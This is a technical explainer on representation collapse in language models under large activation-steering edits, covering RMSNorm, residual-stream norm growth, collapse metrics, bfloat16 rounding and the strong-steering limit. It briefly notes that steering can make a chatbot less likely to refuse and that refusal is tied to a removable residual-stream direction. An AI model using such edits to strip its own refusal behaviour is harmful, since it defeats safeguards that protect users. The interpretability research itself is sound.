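# Representation collapse in language model hidden states under large interventions

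## The residual stream, normalization and edits to hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. It represents the text internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and researchers can change the model's behavior without retraining by altering those vectors while it runs. A modest alteration can make a chatbot more flattering or less likely to refuse a request. A very large one can make the vectors for different words and different prompts nearly identical, so that the output stops depending on what the user wrote. This loss of differences is called representation collapse. It arises from two ordinary parts of the architecture, a running sum and a rescaling step, and from the uneven spread of the vectors across directions.

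### The running sum

A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It looks up a starting vector for each token, called the embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks. A hidden state is the vector for one token position at one layer. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, has 32 blocks, and each hidden state has 4,096 entries.

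Blocks do not overwrite the hidden state. They add to it, twice each. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write the two additions in a form equivalent to this:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Here h is the state that enters the block and h″ is the state that leaves it. Attention carries information between token positions, so what it adds at one position also depends on the states at earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Norm is the rescaling step. After the last block, the model normalizes the state once more, multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.

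The residual stream is the running sum at each position. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, write out the state at any depth as the embedding plus all attention and MLP outputs so far. A vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 therefore stays in the sum until the end, unless later layers add something that cancels it.

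The original transformer normalized the residual stream itself after each addition. Modern language models typically use pre-norm, the arrangement in the two equations above, where each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream and the stream itself is not rescaled. *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) describes pre-norm as easier to optimize but as letting the residual state grow without bound.

### What normalization discards

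Most recent models use RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper replacement for the older LayerNorm. It divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned number, the gain g:

RMS(x) = √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n)

outputᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x)

The hidden state (3, 4) has a length, or norm, of 5 and a root mean square of √(25/2), about 3.54. With both gains set to 1, normalization divides each entry by the root mean square and gives (0.85, 1.13). The state (30, 40) points the same way but is ten times as long. Its root mean square is 35.4, so the output is again (0.85, 1.13). The state (4, 3) has the same length as the first but a different direction, and its output is (1.13, 0.85). Normalization therefore removes the state's length but keeps its direction. In general, multiplying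 x by a positive number k also multiplies RMS(x) by k, and the two factors cancel in the division.

Implementations add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid division by zero, as the formula in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) shows. The cancellation is therefore very slightly inexact, and fails for a vector close to zero. The gain also changes a state's direction. With gains of 1 and 2, the state (3, 4) comes out as (0.85, 2.26), turned by about 16 degrees. In Llama-3-8B, Gupta and colleagues measured an average turn of about 20 degrees at the normalization before attention and 25 degrees at the one before the MLP. But the gain is the same for every token and prompt, so two states that point the same way still come out identical, which is what "RMSNorm keeps direction" loosely means.

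When all gains equal 1, every RMSNorm output lies on a sphere of radius √n. The learned gain stretches this sphere into an ellipsoid, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the gain alone determines the ellipsoid's shape. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 and other older models use, differs mainly in that it first subtracts the average of the entries.

### Why length still matters

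The length of a hidden state has an effect even if each layer's output depends only on the state's direction, because that output is added to the state.

Attention outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from normalized states, and the MLP applies a fixed function to a normalized state. Since those inputs all lie on one ellipsoid, both outputs have a maximum length that doesn't depend on the length of the stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use this to show that the later layers' total response to an added vector stays bounded no matter how strongly it is added.

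An MLP receives the same normalized vector for the earlier states (3, 4) and (30, 40), so it adds the same update to each, say (−0.8, 0.6), which has length 1 and is at a right angle to both. The short state becomes (2.2, 4.6), turning by about 11 degrees, while the long state becomes (29.2, 40.6), turning by about 1 degree. The next layer depends only on the state's direction, so the update changes its input substantially when the state is short and very little when it is long. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) makes the complementary point that one coordinate of a hidden state can become very large without much changing what the next block computes.

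### Norms grow with depth

In trained models, the hidden states that reach later layers are longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* (Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy derivation of this growth. Suppose the stream is a sum of L contributions, each of length 1 and pointing in an independent random direction. The expected squared length of the sum is then L, so its typical length is √L. A model with 32 blocks makes 64 contributions, which gives a length of about 8. A further contribution would need to be about that long to overwrite the existing state.

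Real contributions are not independent. The exact relation, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, write out, is

‖h + f‖² = ‖h‖² + 2 h·f + ‖f‖²

where f is the update, ‖ ‖ means length and h·f is positive when the update points partly along the state. If updates of constant size all point the same way as the state, its length grows in proportion to the number of layers, a case that *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) expects early in training. If the updates themselves get longer in step with the state, growth is exponential.

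Liu and colleagues report exponential growth, with the mean norm in Llama-3.2-1B rising from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. This example contains an error, because Llama-3.2-1B has only 16 blocks. The figures may belong to a larger model, but they also fit poorly with Llama-3-8B, for which Gupta and colleagues found an average norm of 12 across layers and a maximum of 549 over a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The hundredfold rise is therefore doubtful. The growth itself is not in doubt, since Gupta and colleagues saw it in models from several families and *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes it as well known. *LayerRoPE* also lists designs that try to contain the growth, such as shrinking each layer's normalized input or normalizing each layer's output.

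Csordás and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the residual stream it joined. The ratio was steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again only in the last few layers. Training could in principle compensate for the stream's growth by giving later layers larger weights, but they point out that most training runs use weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which works against this. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026) calls the result "PreNorm dilution", meaning that deep layers have to produce very large outputs from inputs of fixed scale to keep their influence.

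An edit of fixed length also becomes smaller relative to the hidden state as the state grows across layers. If Liu and colleagues' figures are accurate, a vector of length 10 would be slightly longer than the typical state at layer 0 and about one per cent of its length at the last layer.

### Four kinds of edit

The commonest edit adds a fixed vector. To build it, researchers run the model on examples that show some behaviour and on examples that do not, and subtract one average hidden state from the other:

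v = (mean state with the behaviour) − (mean state without it)

h′ = h + αv

This v is a difference-of-means vector. When someone adds it to a running model, it is called a steering vector, and α is the steering strength. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, used pairs of prompts that contain the same multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, so that most of what the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction. They took the states at the answer letter and added the resulting vector at every position after the user's prompt. GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at larger multipliers, so they kept the multipliers within a limited range. The choice of positions varies between studies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues average over all the tokens of 500 generated responses for each side of the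 contrast, and add the vector at all positions of the prompt.

Clamping sets the coefficient of a sparse autoencoder feature to a chosen value. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature and often has a recognizable meaning. If a feature has direction w and current coefficient f, clamping it to c amounts in the simplest case to adding (c − f)w to the hidden state, so the size of the edit depends on how active the feature already was. Many studies instead add a constant multiple of w, which makes the edit an ordinary steering vector.

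Removing a direction takes out whatever part of the state lies along it. For a direction u of length 1,

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Gupta and colleagues show that LayerNorm removes each input state's component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1) when it subtracts the average of the entries. Removing the component along a chosen direction as a deliberate edit is best known from work on refusal, which Arditi and colleagues tied in 2024 to a single direction in the residual stream.

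Rotating a hidden state changes its direction but not its norm, so rotations are useful for testing whether the damage from a large edit comes from the change in norm or the change in direction. Angular Steering, for example, rotates the state within a fixed two-dimensional plane, according to *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026).

### Relative edit size

A raw α is a poor measure of how strong an edit is. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered three small models along unit-length feature directions and scaled the coefficients to the norm of the residual stream at the steered layer. Those norms differ by a factor of 45. The last two columns below are calculated by division.

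| Model and layer | Mean norm | Coefficient range | Edit length ÷ mean norm at the end of the range | The same ratio for an added vector of length 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 20 | 1577 | ±1000 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 772 | ±400 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 19 | 35 | ±10 | 0.29 | 1.43 |

A vector of length 50 is a nudge in Qwen and longer than the state itself in Llama. The natural remedy is to divide. The relative edit size, ρ, is the length of the change over the length of the original state:

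ρ = ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖

For an added vector, ρ equals |α|‖v‖ / ‖h‖. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) gives a realistic example, steering a vision-language model with fear-related vectors. At the layers it edits, hidden states have mean norms of about 244 to 391, and the difference-of-means vectors have norms of 33 to 59. Adding such a vector once, with α = 1, gives a ρ of roughly 0.14. Reaching ρ = 1 would require an α of about 7, an edit seven times larger than any contrast in the data used to compute the vector. The study avoids that scale because degenerate text is expected there.

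Studies differ over which norm goes in the denominator of ρ. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) divides by the mean norm at the layer and uses a fixed ratio of 0.20 to compare depths and models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* scales each addition by the norm of the state it modifies and sweeps the ratio from 0 to 1. The choice of norm can roughly double ρ. In Qwen3-1.7B, the mean of 1577 comes from the prompt, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a mean of about 840 at the positions the model generates. A vector of length 1000 therefore has a ρ of about 0.6 on the prompt and 1.2 on the reply.

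The maximum ρ depends on the kind of edit. Removing a direction can at most remove the whole state, so ρ is at most 1, and for a typical direction it is far less. For a rotation, ρ is at most 2, which it reaches when the rotation reverses the state. For addition and clamping, ρ has no upper limit, which is why the literature on very large edits is mostly about added vectors.

The relative size ρ is a fairly good gauge of general damage. Across the steering settings that Raj tested on Wikipedia text, it had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in prediction error. But ρ doesn't account for the direction of an edit. For example, three edits to the state (3, 4) can all have ρ = 1 and affect it differently. Adding (3, 4) doubles the state, which leaves the output of RMSNorm unchanged. Adding (−4, 3) gives (−1, 7), which turns the state by 45 degrees. Adding (−3, −4) gives the zero vector.

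## What representation collapse means and how it is measured

The relative edit size ρ measures how much an edit changes one hidden state. Collapse concerns the differences between states, so detecting it requires comparing at least two. An edit can move every state a long way without bringing any closer together, for example by rotating them all in the same way.

"Representation collapse" has no agreed definition for edited models, and "collapse" describes several kinds of bad output. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) uses "mode collapse" for a repetition loop in Gemma-2-9B-IT, where a steering vector for analogies worked at strength 1 but produced the loop at strength 2. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) uses "structural collapse" for text too broken to use, which Mistral 7B produced at strength −6 but not between −2.5 and 2.5. Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe a next-token distribution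 that has collapsed onto a few tokens. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use "register collapse" for a heavy preference for a small vocabulary in response to one class of prompts. In Qwen3-1.7B, eight words, including "consciousness" and "existence", appeared at rates of 25–35% on those prompts and at most 0.2% on controls. Because that output depends strongly on the prompt, it is almost the opposite of the failure this report covers.

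Here, representation collapse means that hidden states that differ in the unedited model lose those differences under an intervention. TheLM's states are compared after normalization, because RMSNorm removes their length before each layer uses them.

Some direct evidence also supports comparing hidden states by direction. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect concepts such as sentiment and toxicity from hidden states in seven models. Probes did about as well on states scaled to length 1 as on the original states, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. The study used only four concept datasets, so length could still carry other information.

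### Three levels of collapse

Collapse can occur within a single prompt, when the hidden states at different positions become so alike that attention receives nearly the same vector from each token. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measures the diversity of token states within a prompt using a metric called prompt entropy.

Collapse can also occur between prompts. Skean and colleagues measure this with dataset entropy, which they compute by averaging the token states of each prompt and comparing the averages. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the last token's state from each input. This suits edited models better, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from the last position alone.

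Collapse can occur at one of these levels without the other. An edit at only the last position could make the final states of all prompts identical while leaving the earlier tokens as distinct as before. Or the tokens within each prompt could merge into a single vector that still differs from prompt to prompt.

The third level is the output distribution. If two prompts end in final-layer states with the same direction, the model assigns the same next-token probabilities to both. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a limit of this kind for very large steering strengths, in which the output no longer depends on the prompt. A standard way to compare two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance:

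TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(token) − Q(token)|

The sum runs over the vocabulary. With the ½, which some authors omit, the distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. Suppose an unedited model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after one prompt and "blue" 0.9 after another, with the remaining 0.1 spread identically over other words. The distance is 0.9. If an edit makes the two distributions equal, the distance drops to 0, whether they are peaked on one word or spread over thousands. The distance can also be large when both distributions are sharply peaked, because a model can put 99% of its probability on a single token after every prompt while that token differs between prompts.

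Identical outputs don't prove that the hidden states are identical. A model without collapse would continue both "Two plus two is" and "The number of legs on a dog is" with "four". An output-level test for collapse therefore needs many prompts that should have different answers.

### The geometric measures on one example

Consider four hidden states with three entries each:

(3, 1, 0), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, 1), (3, 0, −1)

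All four states have 3 as their first entry, and their mean is (3, 0, 0), which gives their common mean direction. They differ only in the other two entries. The edit adds (27, 0, 0) to each state, which raises the first entry to 30 and leaves the others unchanged. The original states have length √10, about 3.16, so ρ is about 8.5. A real steering vector may not lie along the common direction, but this choice simplifies the arithmetic.

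Mean pairwise cosine similarity is the average cosine of the angle between two states, over all pairs:

c̄ = 2 / (n(n − 1)) · Σ (xᵢ·xⱼ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖xⱼ‖), summed over pairs i < j

Before the edit, the first two states have a dot product of 9 − 1 = 8 and a cosine of 8/10 = 0.8. The last two also have a cosine of 0.8, and the other four pairs have 0.9. The average is 0.867.

The other measures use singular values. Stack the n states as the rows of a matrix X. The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the sum of the states' squared components along whichever direction makes that sum largest. The next, σ₂², is the same for the best direction at right angles to it, and so on. Together they add up to the total squared length of all the states, so each one has a share:

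pⱼ = σⱼ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The top share is p₁. When X has had its mean subtracted, p₁ is the top direction's share of the variance. The matrix-based entropy and the effective rank summarize all the shares:

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

effective rank = exp(H)

The effective rank is k when k directions split the total equally, so when one direction has the whole total, H is 0 and the effective rank is 1. In the example, the columns of X are orthogonal, so the squared singular values are the column sums of squares, which are 36, 2 and 2. The shares are therefore 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. After the edit, the sums are 3,600, 2 and 2.

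*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) originally defined effective rank using shares of the singular values σ instead of their squares σ². Squaring exaggerates the differences between singular values, so the original version gives higher results.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | Before or after, with the set's own mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | 0.867 | 0.9985 | −0.333 |
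| Top share p₁ | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
| Entropy H (natural log) | 0.39 | 0.009 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank, from σ² | 1.48 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Effective rank, from σ | 2.34 | 1.24 | 2 |

Published values are hard to compare unless it is clear which version of a measure each paper uses. Skean and colleagues cite Roy and Vetterli and state that effective rank is at most exp(H). Under Roy and Vetterli's own definition, effective rank is at least exp(H), as the values of 2.34 and 1.48 show. Two papers also use "anisotropy" for different versions of the top share. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the mean first, while *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses the uncentred matrix. On the four unedited states, the first version gives 0.50 and the second gives 0.90.

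### What each measure misses

A high raw cosine is not by itself a sign of collapse. Hidden states are often anisotropic, and Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, describe high pairwise cosines even for unrelated content. The rise from 0.867 to 0.9985 also looks smaller than it is. The quantity to follow is 1 − c̄, which has a simple geometric meaning. Scale every state to length 1, and the average squared distance of the scaled states from their mean is exactly

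spread = ((n − 1) / n) · (1 − c̄)

In the example, 1 − c̄ falls from 0.133 to 0.0015 and the spread falls from 0.1 to 0.0011, both by a factor of about 90. Dividing the edited value of 1 − c̄ by the unedited value gives the proportion of the original difference that survives, here about 1%. There is no accepted cut-off below which a model counts as collapsed.

Subtracting the mean, the usual remedy for anisotropy, can completely hide this kind of collapse. The edit adds the same vector to every state, so subtracting the mean removes it, and the last column of the table is the same before and after the edit. The model divides each state by its length without subtracting the mean. After that division, the distinguishing entry of the first state is 0.03, down from 0.32 before the edit. Normalizing the states before subtracting the mean doesn't make the effective rank reveal the collapse either.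 Roy and Vetterli prove that multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged, so a cloud of states can shrink almost to a point and keep an effective rank of 2. The centred cosine is even less informative. If n centred states all have the same length, their mean cosine is always −1/(n − 1), so the −0.333 in the table only reflects that there are four states.

Using a fixed reference mean, taken from the unedited states, avoids the cancellation. Subtracting (3, 0, 0) from the edited states gives a mean cosine of 0.998, up from −0.333. But this version is too sensitive to small edits. Adding only (3, 0, 0) to every state raises the mean cosine to 0.867, although more than a quarter of the original 1 − c̄ remains. It mostly detects a shift shared by all the states, which any steering vector produces.

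An average over pairs can also hide partial collapse. Suppose two states are exactly (1, 0) and two are exactly (−1, 0). The set contains only two distinct states, but its mean cosine is −0.333, which suggests high variety. Its effective rank is 1, which correctly indicates collapse.

The singular-value measures have the reverse weakness, because a single long state can dominate them. Adding a fifth state, (0, 100, 0), to the four unedited ones raises the top share from 0.90 to 0.996 and lowers the effective rank (computed from σ²) from 1.48 to 1.03, although the original four have not changed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that, in general, σ₁² is at least the squared length of the long state plus the squared components of all the other states along it. Real models contain such states because the first token's hidden state often has an extremely large value, called a massive activation.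 For this reason, entropy drops to about 0.02 bits in an unedited Llama 3 8B, so a model can have near-zero entropy and still work normally. Leaving out the first token, or scaling every state to length 1 before stacking them, removes most of the distortion.

The largest directions are also not necessarily the ones that matter for a task. When Li and colleagues removed the top 10 directions from the representations of OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell only from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those 10 directions, accuracy fell to 0.155. They found the same pattern in five other models, and also when they used the top 50 directions instead of the top 10. An edit could therefore erase the small differences that a task depends on while hardly changing the top share. An edit can also change the top share a lot with little effect on the task.

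Effective rank depends on how many states are used to compute it. It cannot exceed the number of states or the number of entries in each, so 50 states have an effective rank of at most 50, even if each has 4,096 entries. Comparing an edited model with an unedited one therefore requires the same prompts and the same number of positions for both.

### Other uses of the phrase

Rank collapse is the tendency of attention to make all the tokens in a prompt alike as depth increases. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, prove that the output of a network made only of attention layers converges to a matrix with identical rows. They track the residual, which is what remains of the matrix after subtracting the single row that best fits all of its rows. Apart from constants, each layer cubes their bound on the residual, so a bound of 0.1 becomes 0.001 after one layer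 and a billionth after two. MLPs slow the convergence, and normalization doesn't prevent it. Skip connections, which carry each state past a layer unchanged, are the main protection, and they also preserve an added steering vector.

Different long inputs can produce nearly the same final state without any edit. In *Transformers need glasses!* (2024), Barbero, Banino and colleagues compare a sequence with a copy that repeats its last token once more. If position information fades with distance, the two final states become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. In Gemma 7B, the difference for sequences of repeated ones approached the limit of numerical precision at a length of around 50. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the states apart in a copying task. This collapse between prompts affects only particular pairs of similar inputs, whereas a very large edit can affect unrelated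 prompts too.

In fine-tuning, representational collapse means the loss of general-purpose features. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) trained the RoBERTa model on sentiment classification, froze it, and tested how well a linear layer on top could learn six other tasks. Standard fine-tuning did worse than methods that limit how far the representations move. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) adds a mathematical score of the representations' diversity to the same kind of test. A model can fail these tests while its hidden states remain far apart, if they differ only in ways that matter for the task it was trained on. Aghajanyan and colleagues also caution against measuring the damage by distance from the original representations, since adding the same vector to every representation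 changes the distance but not what the representations can express. This holds when a new linear layer is trained on the result, but not when a model's hidden states are edited and its later layers keep their fixed weights. Those layers receive the states only after normalization, which shrinks the differences between states to almost nothing if the added vector is large enough.

Research on training uses "collapse" in two other senses. Li and colleagues use "representational collapse" for an early phase of pretraining when states concentrate along a few directions and the model produces repetitive text. *RankMe* (2022) uses effective rank to assess "dimensional collapse" in self-supervised learning, meaning that a network's representations occupy only some of the available dimensions.

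## How a large added vector makes different hidden states alike

Adding the same vector to two hidden states x and y does not bring them any closer together, because the vector cancels in the difference:

(x + αv) − (y + αv) = x − y

The distance between the states is therefore the same at every steering strength, but their lengths change. A large αv moves both states far from the origin in the same direction. The next normalization then divides each state by its new, larger length, which shrinks the difference between them.

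### How much a difference shrinks

Let D be the distance between the two states, and let a and b be their lengths after the edit. If we scale both states to length 1, the distance d between them is given exactly by

d² = (D² − (a − b)²) / (ab)

When the lengths are equal, d is D/a. Two states that lie 10 apart end up 0.5 apart if both have length 20, but 0.01 apart if both have length 1,000. The term (a − b)² removes the part of the distance that comes only from a difference in length. For large α, a − b approaches the difference between the states along v, so the difference along v disappears first.

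*Chaos in reason* (2026) derives the same effect for small differences. With all gains equal to 1, the derivative of RMSNorm is a projection that removes any change along the state, divided by the state's root mean square. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) traces this division to a general rule. If rescaling the input doesn't change a function's output, the function's derivative is inversely proportional to the input's scale. For LayerNorm, the relevant scale is the spread of a state's entries around their average, so the state (100, 100, 100) has zero scale despite its length. Adding a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1) to every state therefore has no effect in a LayerNorm model, but in an RMSNorm model it shrinks differences as any other vector would.

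Attention and MLP layers can enlarge the small differences that normalization leaves. *Chaos in reason* describes this as stretching, and normalization as the "folding" that counteracts it. But the layers' weights are fixed, so they can enlarge a small difference only so much, while normalization shrinks differences without limit as α grows. The added vector also stays in the residual stream, so every later normalization, including those before attention, divides by the large length again. Scaling the edited state back to its old length doesn't help, because its direction stays the same. Aparin and Gaintseva found very similar behaviour with and without such rescaling.

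### Ten states at four strengths

Suppose that ten hidden states have a norm of 100 each and are all at right angles to one another. The steering vector v has length 1 and is at right angles to all ten, so the relative edit size ρ is α/100. By Pythagoras' theorem, each edited state has length √(100² + α²). The dot product of any two edited states is α², because all the original dot products are zero. The cosine is therefore

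cos = α² / (100² + α²) = ρ² / (1 + ρ²)

| Strength α | ρ | Length of each state | Distance between two states | Distance after scaling to length 1 | Cosine | Effective rank, from σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 141 | 1.41 | 0 | 10 |
| 100 | 1 | 141 | 141 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.3 |
| 300 | 3 | 316 | 141 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.6 |
| 1000 | 10 | 1005 | 141 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.1 |

The effective rank falls because the direction of the average state accounts for a growing share of the total squared length. That share is (1 + 10ρ²) / (10 + 10ρ²), and the other nine directions split the rest equally. At α = 100, the average direction's share is 0.55 and each of the others has 0.05. At α = 1000, the average direction's share is 0.991. Roy and Vetterli's original definition of effective rank, which uses unsquared singular values, gives a slower decline, to 8.9, 5.8 and 2.8 at α = 100, 300 and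 1000.

The collapse is gradual as the added vector grows. Since 1 − cos equals 1/(1 + ρ²), half of the original difference remains at ρ = 1, a tenth at ρ = 3 and about 1% at ρ = 10. The same proportions hold for states that start with a nonzero cosine similarity, if they have equal lengths and v is orthogonal to them. Real steering vectors often point partly along the states or against them, which changes these proportions.

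### Why nothing is strictly erased

The edit is reversible at any finite strength, since subtracting αv recovers the original states. Normalization can make two edited states identical only if one is an exact multiple of the other. For two states that point in different directions, this requires v to lie in the plane they span, and even then it can happen at only one value of α. This is very unlikely when each state has 4,096 entries.

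The scaled states in the last row of the table are still 0.14 apart, and a newly trained classifier could separate them by using larger weights. The model's later layers have fixed weights, so "collapse" at finite strength means that the differences have become too small for these layers to respond to.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different last-token states in an unedited model. The squared distance between two prompts' states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights gives the two prompts different states. Random initialization therefore avoids the zero set with probability 1, and the paper shows that gradient descent doesn't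 move the weights into it.

They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. Their theorem doesn't cover steering, but the same argument probably applies, because adding a fixed vector is also a smooth operation. That would help little in practice, since the theorem guarantees only that the distance between two states isn't zero, and even a distance of a billionth satisfies it.

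### How rounding can erase a difference

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, and Nikolaou and colleagues say that quantization, which rounds values to a coarse grid, is one way to produce collisions. Language models usually hold their hidden states in a 16-bit format such as bfloat16, which has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains that the hardware rounds each sum to fit the seven fraction bits. Bfloat16 therefore has only 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next, so they are 1 apart between 128 and 256, and 4 apart between 512 and 1,024.

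In this format, 200 + 0.1 equals 200. *Collage* (Yu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to define "lost arithmetic". Suppose an entry is 0.1 in one hidden state and 0.4 in another, and steering adds 200 to both. Both entries become exactly 200. Subtracting 200 then gives 0 in both cases, so this change, unlike the shrinking, is irreversible. Barbero and colleagues rely on the same rounding for their long, similar prompts, where the differences fall below the format's precision without any edit.

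Rounding of this kind needs a much larger edit than the geometric effect does. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026), which concerns changes to a model's weights, gives the thresholds for bfloat16. A change smaller than 1/512 of the stored value always disappears, and changes of up to 1/256 disappear for some values. If the states of norm 100 from the example, and v, are each spread evenly over 4,096 entries, each entry of a state is about 1.6 in size, and at α = 1000 the steering vector adds or subtracts about 16. In that range, bfloat16 values are at most 0.125 apart, so most of the information survives. Reliable erasure would take a ρ of about 500, by which point the cosine between states is already 0.999996. Normalization has then already largely collapsed the states, and rounding makes the collapse permanent. Real vectors are uneven,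 so entries where v is large lose their differences earlier, and entries where v is near zero may never lose them.

Rounding can also erase small updates from later layers. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) lists residual stream sums among the places where bfloat16 rounding occurs. If an edit has pushed an entry to 1,000 and a layer adds 1.5, the result rounds back to 1,000. An edit after the tenth of 32 blocks leaves 44 further additions, two per block. If each adds 1.5, the entry should rise by 66 in total, but it stays at 1,000. *Lost in Rounding* (2026) describes the same problem in models that carry a recurrent state from token to token, where a run of small updates can have no effect.

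In a coarser number format, a smaller added vector can make two states round to the same values. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, considers rounding every entry of a hidden state to a grid with step δ. Let m be the smallest distance between any two states, each with n entries. Rounding moves an entry by at most δ/2 and a whole state by at most √n · δ/2, so two states cannot merge if δ is less than m/√n. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, von Strauss rounded the last-token states themselves and found no collisions with 8 bits per entry but 1,713 colliding pairs with 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers.

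The grid in that experiment has to cover the largest entry in the layer, so its step grows with that entry. A large steering vector would raise the largest entry without changing the distances between states, which would make collisions more likely at any given number of bits. This is an inference, because von Strauss studied only unedited models. At ordinary steering strengths, rounding seems to matter little. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) reports that steering against toxic text still works after 8-bit and 4-bit quantization, although the 4-bit version shifts the average hidden states by 7–11% and makes the models slightly more repetitive.

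### The limit of very strong steering

Taimeskhanov and colleagues follow the effect of an added vector through to the model's output. They add αv at some layer and write the state after the last block as

h_final = h + αv + R(α)

Here h is the state before the edit, and R(α) is the sum of everything that the later attention and MLP layers add. Because those layers receive only normalized states, R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, and h doesn't depend on α at all. As α grows, αv outweighs both, and the direction of h_final approaches that of v. The final normalization discards the length. With W as the output matrix, the token scores, or logits, approach

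Norm(v) Wᵀ as α → +∞, and Norm(−v) Wᵀ as α → −∞

Neither expression contains the prompt, so in the limit the model gives the same next-token probabilities after every prompt, and the total variation distance between the next-token distributions for any two prompts is zero.

The proof also gives a rough estimate of how close h_final is to the direction of v. If h + R(α) is never longer than B and the added vector αv is longer than B, the angle between h_final and v is at most arcsin(B / (α‖v‖)). With B = 500 and an added vector of length 50,000, the angle is at most about 0.6 degrees.

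The only assumptions are that the model normalizes the input of every layer and the final state, as nearly all current models do, and that the added vector is nonzero at every position. For LayerNorm, the vector must also be nonzero after subtracting the average of its entries, which excludes multiples of (1, 1, …, 1). The vector doesn't need to represent a concept, so a random one would produce the same kind of collapse. Clamping a feature to an ever larger value has the same limit, because the growing part of the edit is a multiple of one fixed direction.

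### Token probabilities that rise and fall

For strengths below the limit, Taimeskhanov and colleagues use a much simpler model, in which each context has its own freely trained vector and the logits are W times that vector. The model has no attention, MLP or normalization. They assume it has learned its training data perfectly. They also assume that the vocabulary divides into separate concepts, and that each concept's tokens are more likely after contexts of that concept.

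The important quantity is a token's log-odds M. This is the average log probability of the token in the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting contexts. Steering multiplies each token's original probability p by exp(αM) and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The probability of a token with log-odds M changes at the rate

d(log probability)/dα = M − (current average of M over all tokens)

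The average rises with α, as probability moves to tokens with higher log-odds. A token therefore gains as long as its own M is above the average, and loses once the average has overtaken it. Only the tokens with the highest M of all keep rising. Here is an invented vocabulary of three tokens, steered towards joy:

| Strength α | "ecstatic", M = 2 | "happy", M = 1 | "table", M = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
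| 0 | 1% | 9% | 90% |
| 1 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 9% |
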